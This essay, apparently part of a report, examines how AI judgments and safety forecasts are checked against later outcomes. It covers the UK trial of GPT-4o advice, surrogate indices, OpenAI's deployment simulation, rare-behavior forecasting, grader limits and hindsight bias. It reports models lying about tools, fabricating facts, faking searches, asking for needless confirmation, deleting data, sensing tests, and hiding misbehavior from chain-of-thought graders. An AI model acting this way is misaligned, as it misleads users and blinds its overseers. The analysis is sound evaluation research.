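Analysts can reach different answers even with the same data and the same wait. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their analysis, each with a different combination of reasonable choices. Of the 22 versions that compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 showed that programmers modified code by the agent Devin sooner than human code. But one later edit can change hundreds of lines in a project, so the lines aren't independent. After the researchers allowed for this, only three versions still showed the difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Anyone who chooses the unit, the window and the comparison after seeing the results can therefore often get the answer they prefer.

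### A survey after two or three weeks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran one of the few trials that followed people after they took a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 2,302 adults from a broadly representative UK sample. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about their situation, and then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

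The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups received personal advice from GPT-4o, each with a different combination of instructions. The instructions either stressed safety or did so only minimally, called for either specific actions or general advice, and either included the participant's personal details or left them out. The ninth group, the control, talked with the same model about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants reported what they had done and how they felt.

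In the advice groups, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobby group. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, and the other two features had no clear effect. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, and 62 percent of those who rated their problem as very severe still reported following the advice.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem were slightly worse off than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had almost vanished, at −0.02 (plausible range −0.07 to 0.04). Between 6 and 8 percent of participants in each group got noticeably worse on short tests for depression and anxiety, at similar rates regardless of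 topic.

People who followed the personal advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, but this difference may not be due to the advice. In the hobby group, which served as the control, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions were also ahead of those who didn't, by 0.17. Perhaps acting on any suggestion helps, or perhaps people who are ready to make a change both follow advice and feel better. The trial had no group that skipped the chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

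The researchers did not check what participants did. Someone whom GPT-4o told to exercise more might count a single walk as following the advice, or say they followed it because the researchers seemed to hope they had. The 59.5 percent in the hobby group is also hard to interpret, because trying a new board game is much easier than confronting a manager. Self-report is less of a weakness for measuring well-being, because researchers mostly have to ask people about it anyway, but participants' expectations can influence those answers too.

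The trial's evidence on safety came mainly from an automated grader, which checked each of GPT-4o's messages for harmful advice before the participant saw it. If the grader flagged a message, the system replaced it with a new one. After reviewing the flagged messages by hand, the researchers concluded that 0.09 percent of all messages were potentially harmful and that 22 participants would have seen at least one. This review couldn't find harmful messages that the grader had missed. The grader was trained on ratings from professionals, whose agreement with one another was low, ranging from 0.11 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples, the grader separated safe advice from clearly harmful advice with 96 percent accuracy.

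The grader's verdicts are immediate feedback, and the trial could have tested them against what happened to people. But the filter removed the messages needed for that test, so those outcomes are missing. The well-being results therefore describe GPT-4o with a filter that ordinary users did not have.

Each participant also had only one conversation. The most serious concerns are about vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot intensively for months, and Luettgau and colleagues avoided that situation partly for ethical reasons. Although the follow-up was short, the GPT-4o version they tested was from May 2024, about 18 months before the paper appeared.

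Surveys can cover longer use, but keeping people in them is difficult. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, used several waves of a US survey to imitate a randomized trial of frequent AI use. They found no significant link between frequent use and later symptoms of depression, but only 16.3 percent of the 19,099 people in the first wave returned. If people who became depressed were less likely to answer again, the survey would understate any harm. Statistical weighting can correct for this only to the extent that people's first answers predict who drops out.

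### Predicting an outcome that takes years

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later one. Cancer researchers, for example, may use tumor size in place of survival. One early measurement rarely reflects everything that matters, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into a prediction of the later outcome.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new career assistant will raise people's incomes nine years from now. It needs two sets of data. One contains older records of people whose early results S (such as enrolling in a course or finding work in the first year) and eventual income Y are both known, along with background facts X such as age and education. From these the company estimates the surrogate index, the average eventual income of people with given early results and background:

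μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The other set comes from a new experiment in which the company gives people either the new assistant or the old one at random. It waits only for the early results, uses the index to predict each person's income, and compares the averages:

Estimated effect = average of μ(S, X) with the new assistant − average of μ(S, X) with the old one

Random assignment ensures the two groups are alike to begin with. The estimate also depends on two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the early results capture the assistant's whole effect on income. Formally, once the company knows S and X, knowing which assistant a person used does not help it predict Y. Comparability means that people with the same S and X have the same average income in the older records as in the new experiment. The formal version requires the whole distribution of incomes to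 match. A change in the job market could break comparability even if the assistant works as expected.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program from 1980s California with nine years of results. In Riverside County, the program raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and built an index from three other places, using each person's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters. The index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. Someone who assumed that the effect in the first six quarters would last would have predicted 11.7 points, which was too high because the program's early advantage faded.

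This result is impressive, although the test was fairly favorable to the index. The early results included employment itself, and the first six quarters were also part of the nine-year average the index was predicting. With one quarter of data instead of six, the index predicted a gain of only 1.1 points. The researchers also found small but statistically clear violations of comparability between Riverside and the other places. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the assumptions, and a company can't test them until it has some of the late outcomes.

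A surrogate can even point the wrong way. Suppose the older records show that 60 percent of people who sent at least ten job applications in their first month had a job a year later, compared with 40 percent of people who sent fewer. A new assistant raises the share who send ten applications from 50 to 80 percent. The index predicts:

Old assistant: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50% in work

New assistant: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% in work

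But the new assistant gets these numbers by sending hasty applications for unsuitable jobs. Of the people who send at least ten applications with its help, only 45 percent have a job a year later. The true result is:

New assistant: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 40% = 44% in work

The company expects a gain of six points but gets a loss of six. Surrogacy fails because the assistant changed the quality of the applications as well as their number. Athey and colleagues give a similar example in which clicks predict purchases for informative advertisements but not for clickbait. They recommend using several surrogates, such as clicks and time spent on the website. The career company could likewise use the number of interviews as a second surrogate, since hasty applications would rarely lead to interviews.

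*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that won approval because it reduced irregular heart rhythms, which were associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a measurement can predict which patients survive and still fail to predict a treatment's effect on survival. The treatment may affect survival directly, for example by being toxic, in a way the measurement doesn't capture.

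Chatbots came into wide use only after late 2022, so nobody has nine years of results from their users. A company could estimate the link between early employment and later income from records of people who never used a chatbot, but it would have to assume that the link is the same for people who do. Many people also use an assistant every day, which makes it a continuing treatment. According to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, such treatments need a different approach from earlier surrogate methods, which often estimate the lasting effects of a short treatment, such as a training course.

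The surrogate index also estimates an average effect across many people, so it can test a judgment that one assistant is more helpful than another, but not a judgment that the advice to one warehouse worker was good.

### How to choose

The best outcome to wait for is the earliest event that would reveal the harm or benefit the judgment was about. A crash shows up within a day, so waiting three months only gives other causes time to affect the result. Bad tax advice may go unnoticed until the tax office writes, so thankful messages before then don't show whether the advice was good.

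Whoever reports the outcome must be able to know it. A customer can report that a parcel arrived but not that a database is correct, so the company should check the database record directly. It should also ask whether the model or the overseer could make the reported outcome look better without improving the actual result. A model can earn thanks through flattery, and a reviewer who also decides which changes to revert can use those decisions to make their earlier judgments look right. It is worth waiting longer for an outcome that neither of them controls.

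The company needs something to compare the outcome with. Without the hobby group, the people in the UK trial who followed the advice would have made it look effective. Random assignment gives the best comparison, and similar cases give the next best. The company should also estimate how many cases will have no recorded outcome, since a survey that loses most of its participants may be less informative than an earlier measurement that covers nearly everyone.

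How long a delay is acceptable depends on the decision the outcome will inform. If a company replaces its AI reviewer every six months, an outcome that takes a year to arrive can't help it decide whether to keep the current reviewer, though it may show which kinds of change reviewers tend to misjudge. The company can use an early outcome for the decision and keep following a random sample of cases until the late outcome arrives. The sample will show whether the early outcome still predicts the late one. The company should repeat this check whenever it changes the model, because a new model may produce the early outcome in new ways that don't lead to the late one.

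## Checking safety forecasts after a model is released

A company that judges a new model fit for release is relying partly on a forecast of how often the model will misbehave. Ordinary safety tests don't provide one. Developers write many of the test prompts by hand or choose them because they are difficult, so a model that fails 5 percent of a test might fail far less often with ordinary users. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In June 2026 OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release and then scoring the forecast (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

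### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and keep only the conversation up to and including each message. They call this part the prefix. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply to each prefix in a setting that imitates the live product.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior missing from the researchers' list. The researchers add any that matter, write a grader (a prompt that tells another model what to flag) for each kind, and freeze the graders. The forecast for each kind is the share of simulated replies that its grader flags. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 replies and compare the results with the forecasts.

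These forecasts can be checked soon after release because the outcome is the model's behavior rather than its later effects on people. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used replies from its second and third weeks in service. In all, they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those.

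GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, did all the grading. It checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search or claiming to be working in the background.

Using prefixes from real conversations largely solves the problem of models recognizing a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. For every traditional test the researchers tried, the figure was at least 98.9 percent.

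### How blind the GPT-5.4 forecast was

The researchers registered three predictions about GPT-5.4. They expected the simulation's forecasts to be better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. They also expected them to be better than forecasts based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. To convert the test results into rates, they fitted a line for each kind of content, using earlier models' test results and real rates. They used a version of the log score for both comparisons.

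The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. They assumed that their audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times. A behavior at the 3-in-100,000 rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000 replies, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times would be about 0.5%.

The team first registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model had been in public use for about six weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, and they found two mistakes after looking. One had made the challenging prompts seem less accurate than they were, and the other was a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate that had favored the simulation.

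This table gives the p-value at each stage, which is roughly the probability of a result at least this favorable to the simulation if it were no better than its rival.

| Forecast | Against "same rate as last time" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

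The team therefore made the April forecast without seeing the outcomes, but after the release. They could have formed an impression of GPT-5.4 from ordinary use by then, although nothing in the paper suggests that this guided the update. The only forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues explain all this in an appendix and warn against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation. OpenAI's announcement describes the forecasts as pre-registered and doesn't mention the update.

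### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues could compare it with the challenging prompts in 27 cases (nine kinds of disallowed content in each of three releases). The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

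Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, although a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents these figures as results of the GPT-5.4 study. The simulation was right about all four. The other nine cases come from earlier models, whose deployment the researchers simulated after release. The challenging prompts were wrong in three cases on extremism, where they had produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller gap.

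Forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

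In the direct comparison, too, the simulation beat the "same rate as last time" forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse. Individual forecasts varied widely, as these examples show (rates are per 100,000 replies).

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
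| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was excellent. A company wants to know before release if a behavior is about to triple, and a forecast of no change can never provide that warning. But the simulation's error on fabricated facts lowered its average score slightly more than its forecast on tools raised it.

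The worst error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast implied that this behavior would become much rarer than under GPT-5.2, so a company relying on it would have stopped worrying about the problem. Instead, the behavior became three times as common, and the observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

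Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 comparisons where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It won only 3 of 9 where they had changed less. This split is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on the rates that changed, and nobody knows before release which rates will change. In the existential risk tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change.

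As predicted, the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the audit detects them, which has been tested only with calculator hacking. That behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, the audit would have found it in time. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so the test is weak evidence of how well the audit would detect a rarer or subtler behavior.

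### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue prefixes from its own real conversations. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate of some behavior when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) the rate in real use. Then

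r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error. The ratio of r(5.4 → 5.2) to r(5.4 → 5.4) measures the error from the change in conversations, because the model and the simulation are the same in both. The ratio of r(5.4 → 5.4) to r(5.4) measures the error from the simulation, because the conversations come from the same release. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the two errors partly cancel, and a forecast can be right by luck.

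Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. This is fairly encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

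However, conversations drift over time. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI also edits its models' standing instructions while they are in use. A rise in bad replies after a release may therefore have little to do with the new model, which is another case of confounding. Williams and colleagues took prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent weeks would have been better.

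Tools are harder to simulate than conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to other programs, and the results depend on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the company is trying to forecast. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, they gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

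They tested the result on sessions from about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a session's real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help and 49.5 percent when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge, so a new judge might notice differences that this one missed.

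OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model in September, suggests that the problem isn't fully solved. In a similar comparison, the judge chose the simulated ending 42.6 percent of the time. Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of simulated sessions, compared with 0.76 percent of the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of other models, so some of that gap may be due to Astra rather than to the simulation.

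### Forecasts that nobody could score

OpenAI published more forecasts in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, with a simulation of GPT-5.5 instead of with GPT-5.5's real traffic. If the simulation makes some behavior look rarer than it is, it probably does so for both models, and the error cancels. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40 percent. OpenAI's test wrongly flags about one in ten behaviors that haven't changed, so either predicted change could be noise.

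The simulation had improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. But the company had changed the method so much that the new measurements weren't comparable with the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, so it could not score those forecasts fairly. OpenAI said it would make such scoring a priority for future reports.

Improving the graders was worthwhile, but it removed the evidence needed to check the earlier forecasts. A developer can avoid this by running the old and new graders on the same sample of real conversations. It can then check the earlier forecasts against the old graders' results. The difference between the old and new graders' results shows how much of any later change in the rates comes from the change in graders.

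### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat this work directly. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. People had agreed to have these conversations published in return for free access to older versions of ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of the conversations, then compared how often the new replies were flagged with how often replies were flagged in real use.

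Forecasts based on public WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behavior 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is useful for spotting a large difference but too weak to settle a close one. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on dishonest behaviors from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

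In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at close to the real rate, although the behavior didn't exist when people wrote those prompts. Their errors were about 37 times as large on six behaviors connected with tools and long tasks as on the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, which gives a model little chance to misreport a long piece of work.

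### Behaviors too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. An earlier method, meant to measure rarer behavior, uses the information about risk that a harmless reply can still contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues, who worked mainly at Anthropic, described it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Their starting point is that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, a single trial will almost certainly look safe. The researchers call the chance that a prompt produces the behavior its elicitation probability, which here is 0.1 percent.

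Small probabilities add up when many people use a model. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 10,000 prompts independently has a 0.01 percent chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is about 63 percent. In practice, a few prompts are often much riskier than the rest, so the forecast depends mainly on the highest probabilities in a set of prompts far larger than the test set.

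To estimate this, Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but spreads out the very small probabilities. Let ψ(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that the upper tails of many distributions take one of three standard forms. The researchers assume one of them, the Gumbel form, for which

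ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

holds approximately when n is large. They find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1 percent, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 percent. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On the straight line, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, to 3.1 and then 2.0. A test with 1,000 prompts can therefore be used to forecast that one prompt in 10,000 will exceed about 4.6 percent and one in 100,000 will exceed about 13 percent, even though the test contained no prompt with a probability that high.

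To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of several dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the highest probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Some misses were large, and the average error was a factor of about 50.

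For most of these tests, the researchers computed the probability of one particular harmful answer. This takes much less computation than generating thousands of replies, but it misses replies that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies repeatedly and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts in that experiment correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether any prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its replies.

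The larger prompt sets stood in for a deployment, but no members of the public were involved. The same model wrote the test prompts and the prompts used to check the forecast, so the check shows whether the forecast holds for more prompts, but not for different kinds of prompts. Real attackers learn from each refusal and try something else. Deployment simulation checks its forecasts against real conversations, but it provides little information about a reply that appears once in ten million. The experiments with prompt sets did not check the extrapolation against a deployment of that size, and Jones and colleagues say that generating enough prompts to do so would be prohibitively expensive.

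### When one grader measures both the forecast and the result

In deployment simulation, GPT-5 Thinking grades the simulated replies and later the real ones, so a forecast can match the check after release even when the grader misses unsafe replies. Suppose it recognizes only half of all unsafe replies about self-harm, and users will receive ten such replies per 100,000. The simulation forecasts five, the check finds five, and the forecast is scored as perfectly accurate. If the grader doesn't recognize some harm at all, both the forecast and the count after release will be zero.

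The check is still useful because GPT-5.4 faced new users, current websites and working tools after its release, and the forecast could have failed, as it did on calculator hacking. When the predicted and observed rates agree, OpenAI has good evidence that the simulation reproduces how often the model does what the grader flags, but not that the grader flags the right things.

Graders can also raise false alarms, which inflate both the forecast and the result. When a behavior is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases even if the error rate is low. The same problem arises with a resolver of outage claims. Williams and colleagues say they reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its safety reports, but that the measurements may still be imperfect. OpenAI also warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors.

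Using a different grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Sheahan and Carroll asked an OpenAI model to judge replies from 15 models by four companies, and acknowledged that it might be "marking its own homework". When they repeated the work with o3, an older OpenAI model, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. But both judges are OpenAI models and may reflect the company's standards for what is acceptable. Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, provides somewhat better evidence. It put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order, although Sheahan and Carroll suspect that both methods may mostly be measuring common, ordinary failures.

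Another risk is that the grader relies on the model's written reasoning. For example, OpenAI's graders count a fabricated fact only if the chain of thought indicates that the model knew it was false. A model that stopped writing such thoughts down would get a lower measured rate in the simulation and an equally low one after release, even if it deceived users as often as before.

Differences in how often models' chains of thought reveal misbehavior may already affect the comparison in the GPT-6 Astra report. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, the grader used the chain of thought to flag serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the report, Astra's chain of thought reveals misbehavior less often than earlier models' did. However, OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are usually recognizable from the actions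 alone, so much of the fall in serious flags is probably real. The evidence is weaker for the milder flags, many of which concern deception or concealed uncertainty.

A developer can test the grader by having people label some of the same replies without seeing its verdicts. A small random sample of the replies it didn't flag will probably contain no misses, so it is more efficient for people to read the replies that a deliberately oversensitive grader from another company finds suspicious, plus a random sample of the rest. Complaints and incidents, like those Anthropic traced on claude.ai, can also reveal misses because they don't depend on the grader.

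## Grading past decisions when the outcome is known

Suppose the payment change that Copilot approved on 1 September causes an outage in October, and an engineer asks whether the approval was a mistake. The engineer can't tell from the outage alone, because a careful reviewer may have read every line and correctly put the risk at 1 percent. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions by language models, notes that outcomes depend partly on luck. Outcomes directly measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision maker had enough information to learn the true probabilities.

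A retrospective grade therefore depends on whether the approval was reasonable given what the reviewer could know on 1 September. This is hard to judge because the engineer now knows about the outage.

### How knowing the result changes the grade

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one outcome as the true one, with a different outcome for each group. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by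 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, the probability given to a British victory rose from 33.8 to 57.2 percent.

Some of that increase could be legitimate, because someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about wars of that kind. So in a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points.

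Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class, students who believed Britain had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, an engineer who rereads a code change after an outage will probably notice the faulty line first and wonder how anyone missed it.

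The effect is well known, but its size is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people.

Outcome bias is a separate error, because a grader who knows the exact risk can still judge the decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The students were told the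 8 percent risk in both versions, so they learned nothing more about it from the death.

Across all the matched cases, a good result raised ratings by 0.70 points. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, yet as a group those seven showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher on average. The effect also appeared with simple gambles, where nothing about the decision could be hidden. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

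Larger studies have found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked more than 2,000 people to rate the decision in the heart case. The average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The questionnaire apparently paired the success with an 8 percent risk of death and the death with a 2 percent risk. If so, the better decision got the lower average rating.

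Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers also wrote a second version of each case that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. In 15 of the 21 pairs, ratings were significantly harsher for the version with the permanent injury.

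Reasonable inference may account for part of those 31 points. A case summary leaves things out, and a permanent injury might be a sign of a lapse that the summary doesn't mention. Baron and Hershey avoided this problem by telling their subjects everything relevant that the decision maker knew.

A grader's explanation may not reveal that knowing the outcome affected the grade. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands gave the same diagnostic decisions 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. But most of their written feedback was about the trainee's reasoning.

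### How far a result may properly move a grade

Ignoring the result completely would also be a mistake, since unsound approvals lead to more outages than sound ones. Call an approval sound if a competent reviewer with the same information would have given it. Suppose that 90 percent of a company's approvals are sound, and that bad results follow 5 percent of the sound approvals and 20 percent of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 approvals, 900 are sound and lead to 45 bad results, while the 100 unsound ones lead to 20. So the chance that an approval with a bad result was sound is

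P(sound | bad result) = 45 / (45 + 20) = 69%.

A grader who knows these rates but has not read the code should lower the estimated chance that the approval was sound from 90 percent to 69 percent after an outage, and any larger drop is bias. A good result should raise the estimate only to 91 percent, because most unsound approvals also turn out well.

A grader who has read the code starts from their own estimate instead of the company's average. With the same 5 and 20 percent rates, the proper changes are:

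| Chance that the approval was sound, before learning the result | After a bad result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 54% |
| 80% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 69% | 91% |
| 99% | 96% | 99% |

The outcome should affect a decision's grade less when the evidence about the decision itself is more conclusive. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, the students had all the facts and probabilities the physician had, so the outcome should not have changed how they rated the decision.

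The grade should also depend on what caused the failure. An outage that began with a power cut at the data center is equally likely after a sound or an unsound approval, so it shouldn't change the grade. But suppose the change deleted a table required for every payment, and that this kind of failure follows 0.1 percent of sound approvals and 5 percent of unsound ones. The chance that the approval was sound then falls from 90 to 15 percent. The company should estimate such rates before anyone looks at the case, because after an outage almost any fault seems like one a careful reviewer would have caught.

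The company can also learn from an outage about future changes without counting it against the earlier approval. If similar changes fail more often than expected, the next reviewer should state a higher risk. But people tend to overdo this learning too. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), people imagined driving a passenger to the airport. A very accurate app reported that 11 percent of drivers were late on one route and 15 percent on the other. After a trip on the better route, the share who chose the worse one next time was 32 percentage points higher if the passenger had missed the flight. The difference was only 10 points among people who had to consult an AI assistant first. However, 30 percent of that group dropped out of the experiment, compared with 6 percent of those without the assistant, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

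### Grading from sealed evidence

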